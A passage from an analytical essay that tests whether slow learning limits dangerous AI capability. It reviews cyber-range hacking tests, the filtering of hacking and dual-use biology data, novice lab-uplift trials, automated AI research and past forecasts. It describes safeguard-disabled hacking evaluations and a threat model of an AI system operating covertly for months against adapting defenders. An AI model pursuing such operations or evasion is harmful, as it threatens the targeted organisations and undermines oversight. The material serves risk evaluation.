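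| Danger | Written material | Can software check success? | Cost of a failed attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking into computer systems | Vast | Usually | Some computing time |
| Knowing dangerous biology | Large | Yes, for facts | Almost nothing |
| Doing the laboratory work | Thin, since much of the skill is never written down | Rarely | Days of work, plus materials |
| AI research | Plenty of code, little about choosing experiments | Often, at small scale | Minutes to weeks of computing |
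| Long operations against people who adapt | Little | Rarely | Possibly the whole operation |

### Cyberattack

Hacking has almost everything a data-hungry learner needs. Programmers have published billions of lines of code and long discussions of what went wrong with it, and an attack on a test system either works or fails.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures models' progress by having them attack "cyber ranges", which are simulated company networks. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range with a small, weakly defended network. AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to make and has no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

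Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, but typically took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The models came up with hypotheses, tested them experimentally and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges.

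AISI says the results support OpenAI's rating of both models as "Critical" for cyber capability. OpenAI applies that label to a model with either of two dangerous capabilities: finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

The test was easier than a real attack in several ways, so the results don't show that the models could break into every company's network. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, notes that AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, that no person or AI system was responding to the intrusion, and that a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The network was also small, with no real users and none of the cloud services that most companies depend on.

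They still count against premise 3. If the Astra models trained on as much text as other leading models, they used about 100,000 times as many words as a person takes in. Despite that inefficiency, they learned a skill that few people have.

A defender of the premise could answer that these models are no longer inefficient at the kind of learning that matters. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on Zero Energy and did badly on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, while GPT-6 Astra solved Zero Energy and did far better on the games. In each Zero Energy run, the model also faced the network for the first time and had to learn about it as it went. Astra may have succeeded because it could learn quickly from what it encountered.

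Dangerous capability may require efficient learning, but comparing two models that differ in so many ways can't settle the question. OpenAI had already rated GPT-5.6 Sol "High", one step below Critical, so a model that was bad at learning new games was still good at hacking. If break-ins like these do require fast learning in context, sample inefficiency is no longer a reason to dismiss the risk, because the newest models can learn that way.

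### Taking the hacking data out

If every skill needed a large amount of its own data, a developer could keep a model harmless in some area by leaving that area out of its training. Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, tried something close to this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model it planned to release for anyone to download.

K3.1 Pro is the earlier Kimi K3 with much more post-training. According to Moonshot's Kimi blog, this included reinforcement learning on hundreds of kinds of task at once. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot noticed the model getting steadily better at exploiting software flaws as post-training grew. Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in its general training text and security exercises among the reinforcement learning tasks. It removed both, kept the ordinary programming tasks, and compared the resulting model with one trained on everything.

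The comparison used Moonshot's own test, in which a model has to exploit real, recently disclosed flaws. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports these scores:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained on everything | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

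The removal doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But the new model still gained 48 points over K3, about five-sixths of the 57 points it would have gained without the removal.

One explanation is that programming skill transfers to hacking. Someone who can read a large program, work out what it does and fix its bugs already has most of the skills needed to exploit them. If so, a developer that has trained a model to program well needs almost no extra data to make it good at hacking, and no developer is going to stop training models to program. Such transfer also counts against Patel's picture of models as a patchwork of separately taught skills, at least for closely related skills.

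Other explanations are possible. Moonshot removed security material only from the later stages, so K3 still had what it had learned in pretraining, and further training may have made it better at using that knowledge. Similarly, in the mathematics experiments, practice on a single problem brought out knowledge a model already had. The filter may also have missed some material. The reinforcement learning mix did contain security exercises, so Maier goes a little too far in concluding that nobody trained the model to hack on purpose and that the skill came from general programming data. To separate these explanations, a developer would have to remove security material from pretraining as well and retrain the whole model.

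### Biology in text

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did that kind of experiment in biology, with much smaller models. In *Deep Ignorance*, they trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without documents on "dual-use" biology, meaning knowledge that could help either medicine or weapons. Their strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a blocklist, about 8% of the pretraining collection.

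The researchers tested the filtered models with questions that are harmless in themselves but cover related knowledge. The usual multiple-choice version was a poor test, because always picking the longest of the four answers scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. On a stricter version, in which the models couldn't compare the answers side by side, the filtered models did no better than chance. They showed no loss in other subjects.

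O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the filtered models on scientific text about the missing topics. They went through the text twice, for a total of about 300 million tokens. A single pass was about three-quarters of all the language that Patel thinks a person encounters by age 18, and all of it was on those topics. The models still strongly resisted relearning. Earlier safeguards, added after pretraining, had failed after less than a tenth as much training.

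This is the best evidence for premise 3 in the area of filtering. A biology student would learn a great deal from far less reading. The models' inefficient learning protected them from an attacker who had the right documents and was willing to use them for training.

The protection has a large gap, though, because it doesn't extend to information in the prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models used it well. A model that had barely learned from hundreds of thousands of pages in training could still learn a fact from one page in its context. The researchers point out that anyone who can find the right page for the model could also read it without the model's help, so the gap may be less serious than it looks for simple facts. It would be more serious for a model that could combine a hundred such pages, and results from 6.9-billion-parameter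 models provide little evidence about that.

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) supports the idea that models don't recover knowledge removed from their training data. It used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject and filtered out individual tokens as well as whole documents. A filtered model with 1.8 billion parameters would have needed about 7,000 times as much computation to match an unfiltered model's predictions of medical text. This gap in computation grew with model size, but it should have shrunk if larger models could work out the missing facts from their other knowledge.

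The subject matter probably explains part of why these results differ so much from Moonshot's. A good programmer can often work out how a program might fail by reading it, but general knowledge isn't enough to work out what a particular mutation does to a particular virus, which has to be tested in a laboratory. Filtering should therefore work better on facts than on skills that grow out of other skills. But the biology models were also hundreds of times smaller than Kimi K3.1 Pro, and their developers filtered from the beginning, which may also explain some of the difference.

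Developers of models that work directly with genetic or protein sequences also filter their training data. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes filtering as their preferred safeguard and notes that the training data for two leading models, Evo 2 and ESM3-open, excluded large groups of viruses or viral proteins. It was unclear whether the findings from language models would apply to these systems, which learn from sequences rather than explanations.

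### Biology at the bench

Much of biology's difficulty lies in laboratory work, which depends on what researchers call tacit knowledge, skill that people often can't put into words. It includes recognizing healthy cells under a microscope and working out which small lapse in technique spoiled a week's work. Text contains little of this knowledge, software can't check it, and each attempt at an experiment takes days.

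Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether chatbots could make up for lack of experience. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory background, mostly undergraduates, and gave them 39 four-hour sessions to attempt a series of tasks like those required for work with viruses. Half could use only the internet, while the other half could also use the best models of the time, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions.

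Chatbots made no detectable difference to how many people completed the core sequence of tasks. Of the 77 people with a chatbot, 4 completed it, compared with 5 of the 76 without one. But participants with chatbots reached more of the intermediate steps in 21 of 22 cases. A statistical model that pooled all the tasks estimated the benefit at about 1.4-fold for a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74-fold (a hindrance) to 2.62-fold.

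Over the eight weeks, participants without chatbots became more convinced that one would have helped them, while those with one became less convinced that it did. Both groups rated YouTube as the most useful resource, perhaps because videos can show the hand movements involved.

On computer-based tasks, by contrast, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to language models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17% across a range of biology questions and coding tasks. The paper describes this as 4.16 times as accurate, but that figure appears to be an odds ratio. Accuracy itself was about three and a half times as high. A model can thus greatly improve a novice's answers on a computer while helping very little with laboratory work.

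Premise 3 holds up better here than in hacking, because the relevant experience is scarce and models are bad at passing on skills that nobody has written down. It is hard to judge how long this will last. The laboratory trial ended in August 2025, and its models are now well behind the best. So few people finished that the trial could have missed a moderate benefit. Recordings of skilled laboratory workers would also supply some of the missing data. Robots can now attempt some simple handling tasks, such as opening jars, after a single demonstration, though these are much easier than keeping cells alive for weeks.

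### Research on AI itself

Automated AI research differs from the other dangers because success could remove the obstacle that premise 3 depends on. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that AI companies can concentrate on teaching today's inefficient algorithms one job, AI research, until AI systems do it as well as the companies' human staff. Those systems could then invent an algorithm that learns at least as efficiently as a person, and use it to learn every other job in the economy.

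Forethought expects the first automated researchers to be faster, more numerous and better read than people, but to need much more data to learn a new skill. It expects this to be true at the point where a company would make as much progress with only its AI systems as with only its human researchers. This view contradicts premise 3 for research, the one skill that would lead to the others.

Forethought argues that a learning algorithm invented in a data centre could also work outside it, because learning algorithms transfer to new domains better than trained networks do. A network trained on chess plays Go badly, but AlphaZero's learning algorithm can master both games. The transformer, invented for text, also works for images, sound and robot control. Evolution shaped the human brain for life on the savannah, yet people use it to do string theory. Once an efficient algorithm existed, collecting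 the data would be quick, since a thousand people recording a job for four months would provide about 300 years of experience.

AlphaZero is weak evidence because chess and Go are both board games with perfect information and fixed rules. The brain is a better example, but it is a single case, and nobody would be discussing it if it hadn't worked. Forethought's practical point is stronger. A company could test whether a new algorithm transfers from programming to, say, unfamiliar office software, and discard it if it doesn't, whereas evolution involved no such test.

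Part of the research problem also suits an inefficient learner. Slowrun, the contest to learn as much as possible from 100 million tokens, lets software score sample efficiency, so AI systems can make thousands of attempts to improve it. But an improvement at that size may not hold at trillions of tokens, and each full-size test is extremely expensive.

Forethought thinks data problems would slow such a process but not stop it, and would be surprised if they more than doubled the time it takes. However, it raises several objections to its own view, and some of them seem more serious than that.

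The most damaging problem for a critic of premise 3 arises before the process starts. Code is abundant, but very little data shows good research judgement, such as when to abandon an idea or which odd result deserves another week of work. Skills learned through reinforcement learning still don't transfer far beyond the tasks used to teach them. If that continues, a company might have to build practice tasks for nearly every part of research, which Forethought accepts could cause a significant delay. Premise 3 would then be true of AI research during the delay.

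Another objection is what Forethought calls a "paradigm tax". A current model understands transformers thoroughly because people have written millions of tutorials, forum answers and programs about them. When AI systems invent a replacement, no such material will exist. The systems might then be worse at using their new method than the old one, because they, unlike human experts, need more than a few papers to learn a method well. They could write the missing material themselves, but that would take resources. Forethought argues that every later invention would carry the same handicap, so each step could still be faster than the one before. That assumes the handicap stays the same size, but it could grow as the methods in use move further from anything people have written about.

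A related difficulty is that much of the measured progress in training may come from better data, which Forethought says companies have obtained by filtering human writing and paying experts. The experiment on small models described earlier supports this, since better text saved more computation than better training recipes did. Once AI systems surpass the best experts, people will not be able to supply better data, and the systems will have to create it themselves. Forethought expects this to slow progress once rather than repeatedly.

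The weakest step is the claim that progress in AI software consists of getting the same capability from less computation and less data. An advance can reduce one and increase the other, as the Chinchilla rule did by saving computation but using more text. Forethought admits that it is unclear how much the sample efficiency of training has improved, and is unsure that new models trained from scratch will match people. Its forecast of efficient learning therefore depends on a wide search succeeding, whether through new training algorithms, better learning in context, data the systems make for themselves or some other approach. That could well happen, but the past trend in computation gives little reason to expect it on any particular schedule.

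Some software improvements also help only when developers train bigger models on more data. Forethought treats this as a shortage of computation rather than data and says it could very plausibly prevent the runaway process. Even then, automated researchers working at a steady pace could improve sample efficiency, though more slowly.

### Where few trials are available

Premise 3 is strongest for harms that nobody can practise. An AI system that tried to act for months inside an organisation it had never seen would need to learn who makes decisions, what counts as normal and which mistakes people forgive. Every organisation is different, so this learning falls under m, and a bad enough mistake ends the attempt. Trained models already learn small new games quickly, but a game that takes eight minutes and behaves the same way every time is weak evidence that they could learn how an organisation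 works. The model that learned on the job from written lessons still failed most of its tasks.

Opponents who adapt create a different problem because they make experience go out of date. Suppose a bank changes its checks after every ten frauds it detects. A fraudster who needs five attempts to find a weakness will get several successes before each change, but one who needs 1,000 will never have a method that works, however long they keep trying. The learner must need fewer trials than the opponent allows, so a thousandfold difference in efficiency decides the outcome here. Bouchard's prediction that a human champion would lose a short match against AlphaStar but win a long one follows the same logic.

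The existing cyber tests provide little evidence on this. Nobody was defending Zero Energy while the models attacked it, and Irregular's outside evaluation, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, found that the model was better than its predecessor at attacking but hardly any better at avoiding detection.

A developer can partly get round the shortage of trials. AlphaZero learned entirely by playing against copies of itself, and a model could similarly practise against simulated defenders who adapt. The results would depend on the accuracy of the simulation. Board games can be simulated very well and computer networks probably quite well, but governments and angry publics only poorly. Copies of the model could also pool what they learn, so amortisation would apply to live experience as well as to training. A thousand copies could each make one attempt and learn from all thousand, though every attempt would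 give the other side another chance to notice.

A human criminal working with a model could also make up for its weakness, by judging unfamiliar situations quickly and leaving the trained skills to the model. Zorz notes that AISI did not measure how much the models it tested could help a human attacker, and that human guidance might improve on their results. Premise 3 is therefore more reassuring about AI systems that act alone over long periods than about people who misuse AI.

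## Dated forecasts and how they turned out

Most people who argue that AI learns too slowly to be dangerous never say what would prove them wrong, or by when. But some forecasts about learning speed have dates, and several sceptics have made predictions specific enough to check.

### What researchers expected in 2016

The most useful forecasts come from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), for which Grace, Salvatier and colleagues surveyed 352 machine learning researchers in May and June 2016. They asked when 32 milestones would become feasible, meaning that one of the best-funded labs could reach them within a year if it chose to. Five of the milestones limited how much experience the machine could have, and between 32 and 44 people answered the question about each. Several of the questions cite Lake and colleagues' paper on human and machine learning, so respondents were in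 effect predicting when some of the best examples for premise 1 would stop being true. The dates below are when their combined forecast reached a 50% chance of feasibility.

The Atari forecast was that by early 2023 a program would beat human novices at half of the games "after only 20 minutes of training play time and no game specific knowledge". The usual Atari 100k test allows about two hours of play. EfficientZero beat a professional tester on 14 of 26 games under that limit in 2021. Novices are easier to beat, so 20 minutes may be enough, but the two-hour results can't show that.

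Another milestone was for a system to play "a randomly selected computer game, including difficult ones" about as well as a novice after less than ten minutes of play. The system could train on other games first. Respondents expected this by late 2028, and it has already happened for small puzzle games. The games in ARC-AGI-3 take successful players about eight minutes, and ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra used an average of 51.7% fewer actions per level than the human baseline.

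Commercial games are harder. According to Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 finished Pokémon Red in May 2026 after about 112,000 steps over several months, and Claude Fable finished Pokémon FireRed in June in about 50 hours. *Hurtling through 2026* argues that Claude was more efficient than a ten-year-old would be, because the child's brain does far more computation per second. But this compares compute, while the survey limited playing time. In Slay the Spire 2, a card game, AI agents using software built for the game won 6 of 10 runs at the lowest difficulty and none of 21 at a slightly higher one.

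Late 2025 was the survey's forecast date for a system that could "see only one labeled image of a new object" and then recognise it in real scenes as well as a typical person. The survey's example was a platypus. Today's image models would probably recognise one, but they have seen platypuses in training. A fair test needs objects that are missing from the training images, and those are hard to find for a model trained on much of the web.

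The translation milestone required a machine to translate a newly discovered, difficult language as well as a team of human experts could. It would do so "using a single other document in both languages", like the Rosetta Stone, which would contain every word it needed. Respondents expected this by early 2033. The Kalamang experiments come closest, because nearly all the benefit there came from translated sentences. However, they compared Gemini 1.5 Pro with one learner, not a team of experts, and the model was still behind when translating into English.

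The strictest milestone, forecast for early 2034, was to defeat the best Go players after "training only on as many games as the best Go players have played". By the survey's estimates, AlphaGo had played about 2,000 times as many games as Lee Sedol. Developers have little reason to use fewer games, since a program can generate as many as it needs.

### Skill arrived before efficiency

The survey also asked when AI would outperform professional testers on all Atari games, with no limit on practice. Respondents expected this in spring 2025, about two years after they expected the 20-minute milestone. In 2020, DeepMind's Agent57 beat the human baseline on all 57 of the usual test games. Grace (2020), in *Atari early*, argues that this probably meets the all-games milestone, partly because researchers had picked 50 of those games at random from a longer list.

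AI systems reached high skill about five years earlier than forecast, through enormous amounts of practice, but no one has demonstrated the 20-minute milestone, even though its forecast date passed more than three years ago. Anyone who predicted weak play because learning was slow would have been badly wrong. This is direct evidence against premise 3, at least for games.

The forecast dates for mathematics were much later. Respondents expected AI to match the best entrants in the Putnam competition for undergraduates around 2050, and to routinely prove theorems worthy of top journals around 2059. Planned Obsolescence reports that by August 2026, AI agents had found machine-checked proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open questions, and several systems had achieved perfect scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Both dates now look decades too late. Software can check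 formal proofs, so developers can train a system on as many attempts as they can afford.

The 2016 respondents were not too cautious about everything. In *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, Levermore (2023) judged that 10 of the 32 milestones had happened, while respondents had expected about 9 by then. Levermore's corrected analysis gives them a Brier score of 0.21. A Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probabilities and what happened, so 0 is perfect and always answering 50% earns 0.25. Their score would have been worse if they had expected everything to take one and a half times as long (0.26) or to arrive one and a half times as fast (0.29).

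Levermore found that progress had been faster than expected in text and programming, and slower in games and robotics. This pattern fits the supply of data, since text and code are plentiful, robot data is scarce, and several of the game milestones limited how much the AI could practice.

### How the forecasts moved

Later surveys used almost the same wording. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. They still expected publishable theorems to take 22 years, but they gave all five milestones that limit the AI's experience at least an even chance of being reached within ten years.

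In the journal version, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) report that forecast dates had moved later for 15 of the 18 tasks they compared with 2016. Between 2022 and 2023, a period that included the release of ChatGPT, forecast dates moved earlier for 21 of 32 tasks. Among respondents asked to name a date, the average expected wait for the five milestones fell by 1.2 to 2.5 years. But the surveys were 15 months apart, so the wait would have fallen by that much even if the predicted dates had stayed the same. Chance could also explain each of these changes.

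The 2023 dates also can't show whether researchers thought a milestone had already been reached, because the survey fits each person's answers to a curve that starts on the day of the survey and so always produces a future date. The forecasts also vary with the wording of the question. When asked to name a date by which machines would outperform people at every task, respondents gave a median wait of 17 years, while the answers of those asked for the probability by given dates implied 34 years. We can therefore conclude little from a forecast that misses by two or three years.

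### Montezuma's Revenge and other warning signs

The forecasting site Metaculus has a question on "weakly general AI" that requires a single system to pass a conversational test, resolve ambiguous pronouns, do well on the mathematics section of the SAT and learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. The last two requirements limit how much experience the system can have. It can train on fewer than ten SAT exams, and it must explore all 24 rooms of the game, where rewards are rare, after less than 100 hours of play.

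The site's median forecast was 18 October 2025 when someone opened a related betting market, *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* That forecast turned out to be too early. One trader bet against weak AGI arriving by the end of the year because of Montezuma's Revenge and the requirement for a single system. According to gentic.news' *The Threshold of Weak AGI*, Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, thought an old Atari game was the only requirement current systems hadn't definitively met.

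The hundred-hour limit is about 54 times the playing time Atari 100k allows, so it isn't especially strict. A separate question, Metaculus' *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021), allows less than 30 minutes, and its forecasters at one point expected success by 29 April 2026. Language models make both questions harder to judge, because their training data may include walkthroughs that describe the map. Failure at this game would be weak evidence that an AI system can't attack a computer network.

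In a February 2020 essay in MIT Technology Review, Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, described developments that would give early warning of human-level AI, but set no dates for them. They included systems that formulate their own learning problems, fully self-driving cars and AI doctors. He argued that their absence was a reason not to worry yet.

The first two signs have partly appeared. AI agents ran their own experiments in the NanoGPT speedrun, though people set the goal. Waymo's cars drive themselves, but only in certain areas. Whether the third has appeared depends on how much of a doctor's job the system must do. None of the three limits how much training a system can use, so even a very inefficient learner could meet them. That makes them better suited than the Metaculus question to judging danger.

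### Why sceptics changed their minds, or didn't

In February 2018, Alex Irpan, a robotics researcher at Google, published one of the best-known complaints about sample efficiency, a blog post called *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet*. He pointed out that a leading Atari program needed about 18 million frames, or 83 hours of play, to reach the median human score. In 2021, EfficientZero reached that score with less than two hours of play, about 45 times less, though it was tested on 26 games rather than 57. Irpan's complaint was accurate at the time, but the part about Atari was out of date within four years.

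In August 2020 he had already moved his date for a 10% chance of AGI from 2045 to 2035, mainly because large language models and learning from unlabelled data had gone better than he expected. EfficientZero didn't exist yet, so faster learning in games can't have been the reason. He gave more weight to what developers could achieve with scale.

Marcus has changed his position much less. In March 2022 he published an article arguing that deep learning was hitting a wall. In *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges* (Marcus, 2024), he marked most of its claims "still true" and called the article "right on the money". Most of the claims describe the state of the field rather than predict anything, so they are hard to score as forecasts. He also wrote that driverless cars still had no commercial rollout, although Waymo was already selling driverless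 rides in Phoenix and San Francisco.

His 2018 critique emphasized the need for huge numbers of examples, but the 2024 list doesn't mention it. His complaints there are about unreliability, shallow understanding and the limits of scaling. His confidence therefore no longer seems to depend much on sample efficiency, and better sample efficiency alone probably wouldn't change his mind.

The Decoder reports Chollet's argument that simply making models bigger was no longer advancing intelligence, and that progress since 2024 had come from systems that adapt to a new problem while solving it. He was right about an important part of this, since scores on his puzzles did jump with such systems. In *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, Chollet (2025) also claimed that "large-scale pretraining has plateaued on true generalization". The 2026 scores can't settle that claim, because the new models differ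 in both pretraining and post-training.

His foundation, ARC Prize, made a more specific prediction and has acknowledged that it failed. Before releasing ARC-AGI-3, the foundation expected that AI systems would need many more actions than people even when they solved a game. It now says this still holds for brute-force methods, but that leading models are about as efficient as people once they have worked out how a game works. This is the clearest case of someone revising a view because measured sample efficiency improved. The foundation still doesn't consider GPT-6 Astra to be AGI, because the benchmark's games are small, closed and predictable.

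In a January 2022 interview, LeCun said that no language model, not even a "GPT-5000", would learn from text that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Chatbots could soon answer correctly when asked what happens to the object. This is his best-known failed prediction, but it had little to do with the amount of data. His broader claim, that scaling up language models alone won't produce human-level AI, is still unresolved, partly because developers now add so much reinforcement learning that nobody is testing scale alone.

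A less famous forecast, from a 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, failed more clearly. *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* took that low score as a sign of how far off AGI was, and predicted that models would probably be only "somewhat better" in two years. By November 2026, GPT-6.2 had scored 95.8% on the same benchmark. That result removes the post's main evidence that progress would be slow, though it doesn't mean that AGI has arrived.

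Patel's change of mind is the most relevant to premise 3. In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (June 2026), Patel doubted that training had become much more sample-efficient in recent years and offered to bet that demand for human software engineers would be higher in 2028. The essay left open whether inefficient learners could solve the remaining problems in AI research. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (13 November 2026), Patel predicted that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year, Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away.

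A major reason was the speed of progress in mathematics. That progress is evidence about what AI systems can do, but it doesn't show that they need less data to learn it. Patel seems to have concluded that sample inefficiency remains but is a smaller obstacle than it looked.

### Forecasts that came too early

Optimists have also made badly wrong forecasts. Elon Musk told investors in April 2019 that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Geoffrey Hinton predicted in 2016 that deep learning would replace radiologists, and Marcus noted in 2024 that it hadn't replaced one. The 2016 survey's respondents expected robots to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker by early 2022, and AI to be able to drive trucks by 2027, but later surveys gave later dates for trucks.

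Real-world data for driving and laundry is expensive to collect, and a sceptic who emphasised sample inefficiency would have made more accurate forecasts about both than the optimists did. However, hardware problems and the very low tolerance for accidents also slowed progress. In radiology, reading scans well is only part of the job.

| Claim | Made, and due | What was measured | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
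| Beat novices at half of Atari games after 20 minutes | 2016, for early 2023 | Sample efficiency | Unresolved |
| Match a novice at a random game within 10 minutes | 2016, for late 2028 | Sample efficiency | Unresolved, achieved for small puzzle games |
| Recognise an object from one image | 2016, for late 2025 | Sample efficiency | Unresolved, for lack of a fair test |
| Translate from a Rosetta-stone text | 2016, for early 2033 | Sample efficiency | Unresolved |
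| Beat the best Go players with human amounts of practice | 2016, for early 2034 | Sample efficiency | Unresolved |
| Beat professionals at all Atari games | 2016, for spring 2025 | Final skill | Wrong, happened about five years sooner |
| Fold laundry like a shop worker | 2016, for early 2022 | Final skill | Wrong, too early |
| "Weakly general AI" | Metaculus, for October 2025 | Skill, partly with limited practice | Wrong, too early |
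| A million robotaxis | 2019, for 2020 | Deployment | Wrong, too early |
| Models only "somewhat better" | 2025, for 2027 | General progress | Wrong on ARC-AGI-2 |
| AI will need many more actions than people in new games | By March 2026, no deadline | Sample efficiency | Wrong by September 2026 |
| Under a 1 in 1,000 chance of AGI (Bouchard) | 2025, for the end of 2032 | General ability | Unresolved |
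| More demand for software engineers (Patel) | June 2026, for 2028 | Employment | Unresolved |
| AI matches the best AI researchers (Patel) | November 2026, for about 2028 | Final skill | Unresolved |

The forecasts in this table aren't a random sample, so counting how many were right would be misleading. People repeat forecasts that failed spectacularly, such as LeCun's table example, and forget the dull ones that came true. Brundage, an AI policy researcher, gave 70% odds to more efficient Atari learning and later judged that forecast correct, but hardly anyone quotes it. Undated scepticism is also hard to score, so some of the sceptics' failures and successes go uncounted.

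It is fairer to score a complete set of forecasts written in advance, as Levermore did. In August 2026, the blog Planned Obsolescence scored ten predictions from January and estimated that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than predicted. Progress in mathematics was well ahead of the predictions, but AI was still far from being able to organise a 100-guest wedding by itself. Even a complete set can be biased, because forecasters choose tasks that are easy to specify, and the blog notes that these also tend to be easier for AI.

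## Which measures would inform forecasts of dangerous capability

In games and mathematics, AI systems became highly skilled before anyone showed that they learned efficiently, so a forecaster who watched only sample efficiency would have been caught out. A forecaster who watches only skill has a different problem, because a test of skill reveals a danger once it already exists. An indicator that gave earlier warning would need to pass four tests:

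- It measures learning, not stored skill. A model can score well because its developer bought thousands of practice examples, and that score is a poor guide to tasks for which no such examples exist.
- It moves before the danger appears, early enough for people to act.
- It resists gaming. Developers can train on problems that resemble a public test, and once a number has consequences they have a reason to push it in whichever direction suits them.
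- Outsiders can measure it, or developers can report it in a form that allows comparison between companies.

Measuring how much data a model needs to learn a new task is most useful for forecasting dangerous capability where data is scarce, as in laboratory work or long operations against people who adapt. Data on hacking is plentiful, so testing whether a model can attack a simulated network is a better guide there than any measure of learning.

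### OpenAI's loss curve

AI companies seldom publish the pretraining loss of their models. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November by OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026), reports the loss for models going back to GPT-3.5 and argues that developers should use loss to compare models and to set shared safety standards.

Loss is also called log-perplexity. As Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains, the tester looks up the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, takes the natural logarithm of each, averages them and reverses the sign:

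loss = −(ln p<sub>1</sub> + ln p<sub>2</sub> + … + ln p<sub>n</sub>) / n

e<sup>−loss</sup> is the probability the model typically gave to the correct token. In the table, the losses for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The others come from *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心.

| OpenAI model | Loss | Typical probability of the correct token |
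|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 40% |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 42% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 47% |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.732 | 48% |

OpenAI tested 13 models on the same held-out code from its own codebase. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the results for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities. They fitted two straight lines, which show loss falling by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year from February 2026, 7.1 times as fast. The ratio depends on how the lines are fitted, and a Swedish news article, Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), gives METR's range as roughly four to ten.

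Loss gives fairly good early warning because a developer can measure it when pretraining ends, before reinforcement learning begins. According to overfeed.news, Pachocki also linked loss to particular abilities, writing that a model with a loss of about 0.76 had started producing groundbreaking mathematics and that people should expect further transformative capabilities at around 0.68 to 0.70.

OpenAI's unreleased model was at 0.732 in November. At the new rate, the company would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months and 0.68 in four. Reaching those levels at the old rate would take between one and a half and two and a half years.

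Knowing when models will reach a given loss isn't enough to predict when they will become dangerous, though. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, as saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. Pachocki matched 0.76 to mathematics after the fact. Nobody has shown that a particular loss brings the ability to plan a long deception, for example, or to guide someone through laboratory work.

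### Why the loss fell faster

One explanation, which gw (2026) argues for in *gw's Shortform* on LessWrong, is that OpenAI had a backlog because it failed to scale up pretraining for about two years and then solved the problem. Around March 2026 it finished a model codenamed Spud, which its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. By then it also had spare computing power. Outsiders usually estimate that a very large training run takes three or four months, so there was time for another in the five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2. gw doesn't claim to be certain of this explanation, but thinks any alternative should have to be more convincing.

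The next year should help to test whether OpenAI was mostly catching up. Its loss fell from 0.99 to 0.761 in about four years, an average of 0.057 a year. If it was mostly catching up, progress should slow to roughly that average, leaving its best model at around 0.675 in November 2027. If the faster rate continues, the figure will be about 0.576. Catching up would be a poor explanation for a result near 0.576.

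The bend could also be partly a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that the chart may not correct for this. If the new tokens are 5% longer on average, each contains more text to predict, so a loss of 0.904 per new token is equivalent to 0.861 per old one. The chart would then understate progress in 2024 and make the later fall look more sudden. But the tokenizer changed two years before the 2026 fall, so it can't have produced that fall.

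Toby Ord also suspects that the curve's shape is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts it, but notes that OpenAI admits its test set is small.

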